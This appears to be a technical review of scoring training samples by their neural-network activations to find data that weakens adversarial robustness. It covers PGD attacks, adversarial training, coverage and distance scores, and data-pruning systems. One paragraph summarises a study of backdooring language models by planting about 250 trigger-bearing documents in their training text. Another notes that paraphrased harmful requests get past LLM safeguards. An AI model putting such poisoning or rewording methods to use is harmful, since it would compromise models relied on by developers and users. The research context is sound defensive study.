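# Using internal activation statistics to find training data that harms robustness, and removing it by retraining

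## How can training data make a model less robust?

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) broadly defines robustness in machine learning as maintaining performance and reliability under a variety of conditions. The models discussed here are neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since a network's behaviour comes largely from its examples, some of its weaknesses may come from them too. Researchers have therefore tried to find the harmful examples in a training set, delete them and train the network again. One proposed way to find them is to examine the numbers the trained network computes internally for each example and pick out the examples whose numbers are unusually low or high.

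### A small classifier, layer by layer

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a network small enough to describe completely. It sorts pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST into ten classes. Fashion-MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives it as a grid of 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

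The network consists of layers of units, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. In most layers, the sum then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that image.

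Durgule's first layer has 32 filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to every 3-by-3 patch of the image. One filter might produce high activations along vertical edges and zeros elsewhere. Each filter is applied at 784 positions, so the layer produces 25,088 activations per image. A pooling step then keeps only the largest activation in each block of four. After a second layer with 64 filters and another pooling step, 3,136 activations remain. The last layer, which has no ReLU, turns them into ten numbers, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest number.

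Training sets this network's weights, about 50,000 numbers that start out random. The training program runs 128 images at a time through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Durgule allowed up to 75 passes through the training images. Retraining means repeating this process from new random weights, in this literature usually on a changed set of images. Because the starting weights are random, two runs on identical data end with somewhat different weights, which makes networks harder to compare. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random starts to reduce this effect.

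Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. After ordinary training, Durgule's network reached 91.61%.

### What "robust" can mean

A model can have high clean accuracy and still fail badly when something about the input changes. The kind of change studied varies a good deal from paper to paper.

Most of the work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model err. A change usually counts as slight if the new input stays within a ball around the original. For an input x and a budget ε (epsilon), *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) defines the ball as all points z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. Researchers often measure the distance with the ℓ∞ norm, so no pixel may change by more than ε. A model is robust at x if it predicts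 the right class everywhere in the ball.

Nobody can check every point in the ball, so researchers search for one that the model misclassifies. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as a benchmark attack. PGD starts at a point in the ball and takes repeated small steps, changing the pixels each time in the direction that raises the model's loss. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside it.

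Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack or corruption. Durgule ran PGD for 20 steps from three random starting points per image and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly after all three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
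| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The ordinary network got none of the 10,000 attacked images right. An ε of 0.1 is a fairly large budget, a tenth of the range from black to white. The other two networks went through adversarial training, which attacks the images during training and trains the network on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as the min-max problem of finding the weights θ that minimise the average, over training samples, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss, y is the correct label and δ ranges over all changes within the budget. A robust accuracy means little without its ε. In the table, the network trained at 0.1 keeps almost 73% accuracy at that budget but about 8% at twice the budget.

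Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Durgule's network by between five and eight points, and larger models show a similar loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of that gap is due to differences in network design. The robust CIFAR-10 models had clean accuracy 7.6 points lower, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

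Noise, blur and fog can corrupt images without an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from the ImageNet collection. It measures average performance across the corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst change within a set limit. A network can improve on one without the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence made a network considerably more stable under ordinary perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

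Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, writes this as p_train ≠ p_test, where p is the probability distribution of the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten cases from real applications. In one, a network trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals was 93.2% accurate on new slides from those hospitals, but 70.3% accurate on slides from a hospital outside the training set. A shift can also be just a change in the proportions of different groups in the data. A classifier of toxic comments in the same collection had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but only 56.0% on the demographic group where it did worst.

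A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to the training text of language models, and the trained models then wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Adding 250 documents was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger doesn't help detect a backdoor, because the attacker wants the model to behave normally on those inputs, so the relevant measure is how often the trigger works.

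In a looser sense, a language model is also called robust if it still behaves safely when a prompt changes. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) paraphrased, translated and indirectly reframed harmful requests, and found that models gave unsafe answers to some requests they had handled safely in the standard wording. This setting has no ε, so someone has to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing, which makes results harder to compare than PGD scores. Prompts also drift over time and differ between groups of users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found that these differences lower the quality of models' answers, but they did not measure safety.

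### How a single sample can do harm

The most direct way is poisoning, in which an attacker writes or alters a training sample so that the network learns something the attacker wants, as in the gibberish experiment.

Training data can contain wrong labels even when no attacker has tampered with it. People who label images confuse similar classes, and labels taken from web pages repeat the errors on those pages. A network that trains for long enough will fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until the classifiers reproduced 99 to 100% of the wrong labels in the noisiest human-labelled version of CIFAR-10. By then the loss, the obvious measure to check for bad labels, was much less useful for telling wrong labels from right ones.

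A correctly labelled sample can also make a model less robust. Photographs of a rare breed of dog, or of a chair from an odd angle, have little in common with the rest of their class, and a network may classify them correctly only by memorising them. The usual test for memorisation is whether the network would still predict a sample's label if that sample were left out of training. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Li, Luo and colleagues distinguish these atypical samples from noise. They conclude from earlier work that memorising atypical samples helps a network on new data but makes it less robust to adversarial attacks.

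Shortcuts are harder to trace to any one sample. Suppose nearly every boat in a training set is on water. A network can then do well by recognising water, but it will fail on a boat in a car park. Each boat picture is undamaged and correctly labelled, and deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives background and lighting as typical accidental correlations behind a prediction. Because the problem comes from the combination of samples, a method that judges them one at a time seems less suited to shortcuts than to poison or wrong labels.

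### The hypothesis and its test

The hypothesis is that training samples that make a network less robust also produce unusual activations inside it, so a researcher can find them by their activations and improve the network by leaving them out. A broader form of this idea goes back at least to 2018, when Liu, Chen and Chen reported in *Less is More* that outliers in two sets of digit images made networks generalise better but left them less robust. To detect adversarial examples, they compared the outputs of a network trained without the outliers with those of the original network.

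As a procedure, the hypothesis comes down to four steps:

1. Train a network on the full training set and measure its clean and robust accuracy.
2. Run every training sample through the trained network, record the activations, and boil them down to one number per sample, the activation score.
3. Choose a cut-off and remove the flagged samples, meaning those in the low tail, the high tail or both.
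4. Retrain from scratch with the same settings on what is left, and compare the two networks.

On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, a researcher might average the 3,136 activations that enter the last layer for each image, remove the 1,500 images with the lowest averages and the 1,500 with the highest, and retrain on the other 57,000. Researchers can compute the score in many other ways. Some studies keep the four steps but rank samples by something other than activations. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) applies these steps to language models, scoring each training sample by its estimated contribution to unsafe outputs.

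The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for all.

Every ranking has a top and a bottom, so flagged samples must differ from the rest in some respect other than their scores. For example, more of them might carry wrong labels or triggers, or PGD might fool the network on them more easily. There is some reason to doubt that activation statistics can identify the samples PGD fools more easily. Asante and colleagues proved that a classifier can have a very low loss and a wide margin of confidence at a given point while its outputs change arbitrarily steeply right next to it. Activations on the unmodified image also come from that one point, so I see no guarantee that they track what happens in the rest of the perturbation ball around it.

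Another claim is that the flagged samples cause the weakness. Testing this requires retraining the network without them and comparing it with a control network retrained after removing the same number of random samples. The control is needed because training on a smaller, slightly different set could itself change the result. Li, Fan and colleagues ran this comparison for wrong labels. Retraining without the flagged samples raised test accuracy in all 22 of their noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average, and removing the same number of random samples did not. This is good evidence that wrong labels do damage and that a score can find them. But the score used gradients (the direction in which each sample pushes the weights), not activation levels, and the gain was in accuracy on ordinary test images.

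Early evidence is discouraging for the last claim, that removal does not reduce clean accuracy. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 samples by a quality score, again not by activations, and removed the lowest 20% before adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose consistently across training methods and attack budgets, but clean accuracy fell in most settings. The paper's explanation is that the hard examples that interfere with adversarial training are useful for ordinary training.

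## How are training samples scored by their activations?

The hypothesis requires one number per sample, but even Durgule's small network produces 3,136 activations per image just before its last layer, and there are many ways to summarise them. Most of the scores come from two related fields. Out-of-distribution detection aims to recognise inputs that differ in kind from a network's training data, such as a photograph of a plant given to a classifier of vehicles. Software testing for neural networks looks for inputs that put a network into states its training data rarely produced. Because both fields score new inputs against the training set, several of their formulas don't work for scoring the training set itself unless they are adapted.

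Below, aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i for input x, and a(x) is the list of all N activations in one layer.

### Overall level

The simplest scores measure how strongly a layer responds as a whole:

- layer mean: (1/N) Σ aᵢ(x)
- vector norm: ‖a(x)‖₂ = √(Σ aᵢ(x)²)
- fraction of active units: (number of units with aᵢ(x) > k) / N

The norm squares activations, which gives large ones extra weight. The researcher chooses the threshold k in the last score. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes this score as one of several measures of how much of a network a test input exercises.

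These scores can rank the same sample differently. Suppose a layer has four units, and one image produces the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and another (0, 0, 0, 4). Both have a mean of 1. Their norms are 2 and 4, and with k = 0 their fractions of active units are 100% and 25%. The second image could therefore be in the high tail of the norms, the low tail of the active fractions, and the middle of the layer means.

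Level scores are based on the idea that units learn to respond to patterns in the training data, so an image with few of those patterns should produce a weak response. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) uses the norm as a score for this reason. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) does the same, and found that the norms of familiar and unfamiliar images were easier to tell apart in the second-to-last block of layers than in the last.

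The level also depends on factors largely unrelated to how familiar an image is. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in some large image classifiers the norm varied strongly both between and within classes. Images with little variation in colour, such as plain black ones, often produced small activations. Müller and Hein also dispute that unfamiliar images generally have smaller norms. So a sample in the low tail might be an unfamiliar picture, an ordinary picture with a plain background, or a member of a class with low norms.

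Many networks average each filter's activations over all positions in the image before the last layer. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024), familiar images are more likely to produce very strong activations at a few of a filter's positions, and averaging loses this information.

### Ranges for single units

A layer's overall activation level can look normal even when some of its units have unusual outputs. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) therefore examined each unit separately in *DeepGauge*. They ran the training data through a network and recorded the lowest and highest output of each unit n, lowₙ and highₙ. They called the interval [lowₙ, highₙ] the unit's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. An input counts as a corner case if at least one unit's output falls outside that unit's interval.

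DeepGauge consists of criteria for judging whole sets of test inputs:

- Neuron boundary coverage is the share of corner-case regions that the test set reaches. Each unit has two, one below lowₙ and one above highₙ, so the formula is (upper regions reached + lower regions reached) / 2N, where N now counts all units in the network.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and divides by N.
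- k-multisection coverage cuts each interval [lowₙ, highₙ] into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the test set reaches.
- Top-k coverage is the share of units that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input.

Ordinary data rarely reaches the corner-case regions. In a digit classifier with 148 units, 10,000 test images together reached 9.1% of these regions. When Ma and colleagues moved each boundary outwards by one standard deviation of that unit's output, the figure fell to 0.3%, or one region out of 296.

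Boundary coverage is the easiest of these to turn into a score for one sample. The score is the number of units whose activations fall outside their intervals, divided by N. But it is always zero for training samples because the intervals come from the training data, so no training sample can fall outside them, as Ma and colleagues point out. A researcher would have to take the intervals from other data or narrow them, for instance to the range between each unit's 1st and 99th percentiles. The average training sample would then fall outside the intervals for up to 2% of units, so only a much higher share would be unusual.

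The other criteria are even less suited to single samples. Every input has exactly k most active units per layer, so top-k coverage is the same for all inputs. Feng and colleagues note that k-multisection coverage is also the same for almost all single inputs. A count also doesn't measure how far outside its interval a unit went. The value of coverage is unsettled even for whole test sets. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

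### Density and distance

Another approach is to treat a(x) as a point in a space with N dimensions and ask how far it lies from the points of other samples. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed two such scores. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) places a small bell curve K on each training point and adds the curves up to estimate how crowded the space is around x:

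f(x) = (1/|T|) Σ K(a(x) − a(xⱼ)), summed over the training samples xⱼ in T

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A sample in an empty region has a low density f and so a high LSA. The estimate becomes impractical with many dimensions, so Kim and colleagues used one layer at a time and dropped units whose activations hardly varied.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs only distances between points. Let x_a be the training sample nearest to x among those that the network assigns to the same class as x, and let x_b be the sample nearest to x_a among those that it assigns to other classes. Then

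DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x_a)‖ / ‖a(x_a) − a(x_b)‖.

If x lies 2 units from the nearest member of its own class, and that member lies 4 units from the nearest member of another class, the DSA is 2/4 = 0.5. A higher DSA means that x is farther from its own class relative to the gap between classes. The score does not apply to tasks without classes, such as predicting a steering angle.

When either score is used to rank training samples, the sample being scored has to be left out of the set T. Otherwise its nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero, and every training sample would have a DSA of 0. In the LSA formula, the sample would add the peak of its own bell curve to its density, which would make isolated samples look less isolated than they are. Even with this correction, a group of near-identical odd samples would go undetected, since each has close neighbours. That could matter for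 poisoned data, where the attacker may have planted many similar samples.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the cloud of points with a simpler description. For each class c it uses the average activation vector μ_c, and for all classes together it uses one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages in each direction:

d(x, c) = (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c)

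Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where samples of a class vary a lot. If the variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a deviation of 2 contributes 2²/4 = 1 along the first axis and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this distance as a score for neural networks, computing it at every layer and combining the results. Later work mostly uses only the layer before the output.

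In detection, a new input has no label, so its score is the distance to the nearest class. For training data, this score would miss some of the samples a researcher most wants to find. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" but its activations still resemble those of cats, its distance to the nearest class is small, but its distance to the labelled class would reveal the error.

The formula works best if the activations of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes spread out in the same way. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions and found that some networks violate them badly. In SwinV2, a large image classifier, the activations had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, and some classes varied more than others. As a result, the distance increased with the norm of the activations, and unfamiliar images with small norms were mistaken for ordinary ones.

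Neuron activation coverage, from Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, goes back to single units but replaces the hard boundaries of DeepGauge with frequencies. First, it multiplies each activation by a gradient that measures how much the unit affects the network's confidence in its prediction, and squeezes the product into the range from 0 to 1. With u for equal probabilities on all classes, p for the network's predicted probabilities, D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart u and p are) and σ for the squeezing function, the result is the unit's state

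sᵢ = σ(aᵢ · ∂D(u‖p)/∂aᵢ).

The next step is to look up how common that state was in the training data. If κᵢ is the density of unit i's states over the training data, the unit's coverage is min(κᵢ(sᵢ), r)/r, and the sample's score is the average coverage over all units. The constant r sets how common a state must be to count as fully covered. With r = 2, a state with density 0.5 gets a coverage of 0.25, and any state with density 2 or more gets 1. With this score, a low value means an unusual sample.

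In tests with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the researchers set the cut-off so that 95% of ordinary test images passed. With the new score, an average of 40.1% of unfamiliar images also passed, compared with 50.7% for ViM, the strongest earlier method. The new score did worse on photographs of places, where 73.6% passed with it and 61.6% with ViM.

Neuron activation coverage treats units separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of common values. If two units are always both high or both low in the training data, a sample with one high and one low still gets the full score. The gradient also makes the score depend on both activation and confidence, so a sample can score low because the network is unsure about it.

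Defences against poisoning often use spectral or clustering scores, which are used to find samples that differ from the rest of their class along some direction or form a separate group. For language models, researchers also score samples by their activations along a direction associated with a behaviour.

### Choices that change which samples get flagged

Two researchers could use the same formula on the same data and flag quite different samples.

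**Layer.** Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to something closer to the image's content. Kim and colleagues tested how well their scores separated adversarial examples from ordinary test images, measured as the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one (50% is chance). For one attack on a digit classifier, LSA reached 99.6% in an early pooling layer but only 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images tended to score as less surprising than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best layer depended on the attack. LSA reached 93.3% at the first pooling layer and 63.5% at the third against a one-step attack, but 78.9% and 99.8% against an attack that took repeated steps. With that much variation, a researcher who tries every layer and reports only the best one will probably find something that looks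 like a signal.

Samples can be scored using activations from before or after the ReLU. Scores taken after the ReLU can't separate slightly negative sums from very negative ones, because a unit outputs 0 whether its input sum is −0.1 or −8. This loses much of the information in the low tail. The sums before the ReLU keep that information, but they also include variation that has no effect on later layers.

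**Normalisation.** Dividing a(x) by its norm leaves only its direction, so (1, 2) and (3, 6) become the same point. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that without this step, an ordinary picture of a cat can look out of place just because its activations have an unusually high norm. When Müller and Hein normalised the activations before computing the Mahalanobis distance, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as ordinary fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 networks. But a normalised score discards what a level score measures, so the two may flag few of the same samples.

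Many networks also normalise each unit's activations using their mean and variance over the training data. *ReAct* (2021) suggests that this is one reason unfamiliar images produce abnormal activations, since the normalisation fits only the training data. If so, the effect should be weaker for unusual training samples, because they contributed to those means and variances.

The cut-off for flagging samples can be set within each class or over all the data. If one class has low norms, a cut-off over all the data will flag a large part of that class and few samples from others. Removing the flagged samples and retraining would then also change the mix of classes. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem. When Müller and Hein set the cut-off so that SwinV2 rejected 5% of ordinary test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and from 728 after normalisation. Scoring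 within each class avoids the problem but leaves fewer samples for estimating what is normal.

Suppose seven samples of one class have activation scores of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.4. An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean (1.11) and divides by the standard deviation (0.61). The robust version subtracts the median (1.0) and divides by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median (0.1). The factor of 1.4826 makes the divisor match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

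| Activation score | Ordinary z-score | Robust z-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −1.5 | −5.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| 1.2 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 2.4 | +2.1 | +9.4 |

With a common cut-off of 3 in either direction, the robust z-score flags both extremes, but the ordinary one flags nothing because the two outliers inflate the standard deviation. Among seven samples, no ordinary z-score can exceed √6, about 2.4, however extreme the sample is. Larger classes don't have this limit, but a cluster of outliers can still inflate the standard deviation enough to go undetected.

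The robust version fails when more than half the samples share the same score, because the median absolute deviation is then zero. This can easily happen with a single unit after the ReLU. When scores have heavy tails, the robust version can also flag many samples that are merely part of the tail. Flagging a fixed percentage, such as the lowest and highest 2.5%, limits the number of flagged samples but flags just as many when nothing is wrong.

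The low and high tails of the scores need separate treatment because they can contain different kinds of samples. A very low norm may come from a nearly blank image and a very high one from an image full of strong patterns, so removing both tails at once could mix a helpful deletion with a harmful one. Which tail holds the unusual samples depends on the formula. LSA, DSA and the Mahalanobis distance give unusual samples high scores and the most typical ones low scores, while neuron activation coverage does the reverse.

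A sample's score depends on when in training it is computed. A network with random weights hasn't learned any patterns yet, so early scores mostly reflect simple properties such as brightness. By the end of training, the network may have memorised its odd samples, and their activations may no longer stand out, just as the loss becomes a poorer guide to wrong labels once a network has fitted them. Scores are also specific to one training run, because unit 17 in one network has no particular counterpart in another that started from different random weights. It's therefore worth checking whether several runs flag the same samples.

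### Two systems that drop data to save compute

Researchers already use activations to choose which training data to remove, though mainly to reduce the compute needed for training. Two recent systems remove the data during training, without restarting from scratch.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Forward Blocking*, drop the most *typical* samples. At each training step, a batch of images passes through only the first few layers. The system averages the resulting activations over image positions, shortens them to a list of 128 numbers and estimates how densely earlier samples populate that part of the space. To keep this cheap, it compares each image with 64 centres that summarise the samples kept so far. The importance of a sample x is

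I(x) = 1 / (f(x) + r),

where f is the estimated density and r is a small random term that occasionally lets a common sample through. The system drops a fixed share of each batch, starting with the least important samples, and only the rest continue through the deeper layers. It uses a density score, like LSA, but with the opposite aim to the hypothesis, since it keeps the rare samples and discards the common ones.

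ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reached 76.9% accuracy on ImageNet when the system dropped 40% of each batch, compared with 76.4% when it trained on all the data, and training took 33% less computing time. The choice of layer mattered here too, as accuracy fell significantly when the system scored samples on ResNet-50's very first layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noisy and uninformative activations.

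Alam, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Batch Pruning by Activation Stability*, look at change instead of level. They divide the training data into fixed batches, usually of 128 images for the smaller datasets. On every pass i through the data, they take the standard deviation of a batch's activations after the ReLU in each of several layers, and average these into one number, Xᵢ. They remove the batch for the rest of training if

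|Xᵢ − Xᵢ₋₁| ≤ δ(i).

The reasoning is that the network has little left to learn from a batch whose activations have stopped changing. The threshold δ grows exponentially during training, for example from 0.000001 to 0.00005, so most removals happen late. On ImageNet, the method skipped 57% of the scheduled training data without reducing accuracy and cut computing time by 61%. With a threshold that skipped only 47%, accuracy rose slightly.

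| System | Data and network | Data skipped | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, system | Accuracy, random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 30% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 73.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 72.2% |
| Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| Alam and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 47% | 78.1% | 78.4% | not reported |

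Part of the gap between Wu and colleagues' system and their random baseline may come from how each removes samples. The baseline permanently deletes one random set before training, whereas the system chooses again at every step, so a sample it drops can return later. Alam and colleagues have a better control because they randomly removed the same number of batches as their method did. However, they chose their CIFAR-10 threshold from 45 settings by accuracy on the same 10,000 images they used to report the result, which probably inflates the method's reported accuracy slightly.

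When Alam and colleagues applied their rule to single samples instead of whole batches, accuracy on ImageNet was 70.9%, compared with 78.4% for batches. They suspect that the single-sample rule removed too much of certain classes, whereas a random batch contains a mixture. Testing the hypothesis also requires removing single samples, which carries the same risk. When they replaced the standard deviation with entropy, another measure of spread, the method skipped 75% of the CIFAR-10 training data instead of 25%, and accuracy fell from 95.6% to 89.6%.

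Neither group measured accuracy under attack or corruption, so their results show only that a network can skip a good deal of data without losing clean accuracy. Partial Forward Blocking may even reduce robustness, because it trains the network relatively more on the kind of atypical samples whose memorisation Li, Luo and colleagues link to weaker robustness against attacks. Running PGD on the trained networks would test this with little compute.

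## Do unusual activations indicate weak robustness?

Before removing any data, a researcher can check whether unusual activations are associated with weak robustness. Published results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things. Some recorded activations on attacked test images, some recorded them on mislabelled training images, and others compared whole networks.

### What attacks do to activations

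In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained two common image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD. The layer just before the output layer has 512 channels, each the output of one filter. The researchers averaged each channel over all image positions, then compared these averages for the original and attacked images.

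In networks with ordinary training, the attacked images generally had higher activations than the originals and activated the channels more evenly. Bai and colleagues counted a channel as active if it exceeded a threshold, such as 1% of the largest activation among the 512 channels. Within a class, the original images nearly always activated some channels and rarely activated others. The attacked images activated the rarely used channels far more often and the most used ones less often. Adversarial training narrowed the gap in activation levels, but attacked images still activated some channels that original images seldom did.

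Bai and colleagues then tried to suppress those channels, which tests the link better than a comparison does. Their method, channel-wise activation suppression, adds a small second classifier that predicts the class from the channel averages. Its weights show how much each channel counts towards each class. During training, the network multiplies every channel by its weight for the correct class, and at test time by its weight for the predicted class. With ε = 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD from 46.5% to 48.9%. When they kept the second classifier but left out the multiplication, robust accuracy fell to 44.2%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the method raised robust accuracy from 41.9% to 44.7% at the end of training, but only from 46.6% to 47.4% at the best point during training.

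A recent retest in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce the AutoAttack gain. It used the official code with two networks, three datasets and three forms of adversarial training. Adding suppression lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 50.0% under PGD but fell from 44.3% to 43.4% under AutoAttack. A defence that helps against PGD but hurts against AutoAttack, the stronger attack, has probably made PGD's search harder without making the network more robust.

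The retest also makes the gap between activations on original and attacked images harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues argued that, within a network, a smaller gap in how often channels are active means better robustness. Gonçalves and colleagues built a different module, which rescales activations, and it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.3% to 47.3%. The average activations on original and attacked images overlapped in the network without the module but were further apart in the network with it. The two papers measured different gaps, one in frequency and the other in level, but the second result shows that a gap in level doesn't have to mean a weaker network.

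Even the direction of the change depends on the model. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) reports the largest activation in each layer of three large vision transformers, for one image and its attacked version. Vision transformers are a newer type of image network in which a few activations are often hundreds of times larger than the rest. The attack made the largest activations much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP and somewhat larger in DeiT-III. One image per model is thin evidence, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that the same attack can make images look more surprising in one layer and less surprising in another.

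### Clean and mislabelled training images

Two studies from 2026 examined training samples rather than attacked test images, but the harm they studied came from wrong labels, and neither measured robust accuracy.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) investigated why a network's test loss sometimes falls, rises and then falls again during a long training run. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained three fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The networks had two, four and six hidden layers of 512 to 2,048 units each. They trained the largest for 100,000 passes through the data and the other two for a million. Test loss fell a second time only in the largest network, starting after about 7,000 passes.

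To compare activations, Kubo and colleagues grouped the images by what they really show. For frogs, they averaged the activations of all frog images correctly labelled "frog" and, separately, of all frog images with another label. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two averages:

(a_clean · a_noisy) / (‖a_clean‖ ‖a_noisy‖)

This equals 1 if both averages point in the same direction. It started near 1 and fell as the networks learned the wrong labels, most in the deeper layers. The separation was much weaker in the smallest network. In the deeper layers of these networks, mislabelled images stood out more once the network had memorised them, whereas they stand out less when researchers rank images by loss.

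This result has limited use for finding bad samples. Kubo and colleagues knew the true class of every image, but someone cleaning a dataset knows only the labels, which may be wrong. They also compared averages of large groups, which can differ clearly even if most individual images overlap. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the two groups could separate completely on that measure while having the same layer mean and norm.

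The test images that the two larger networks got wrong also had activations much like those of the mislabelled training images. Some of this similarity is to be expected, because in both cases the network assigns an image to a class it doesn't belong to, and the last few layers have to produce that answer. The similarity therefore doesn't by itself show that the wrong labels cause the errors.

The "large activation" in the paper is a separate finding. In the second layer of the largest network, one of the 2,048 units became far more active than the others. Kubo and colleagues compared it with the root mean square of the other units in its layer and called an activation large if the ratio exceeded 10. At a ratio of 10, the unit would supply about 5% of the layer's squared norm. At a ratio of 45, it would supply half, and a norm score would mostly measure that one unit.

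This unit doesn't support the hypothesis. It was highly active for all ten classes. Its activation depended on what the image showed and hardly at all on the assigned label, so mislabelled images of frogs activated it about as much as correctly labelled ones. Its activation also grew when the test loss began to fall again, so in this network very high activation accompanied improvement. The two smaller networks also developed large activations near the end of training, but their test loss didn't fall a second time. The evidence linking the large activation to better predictions therefore comes from only one network.

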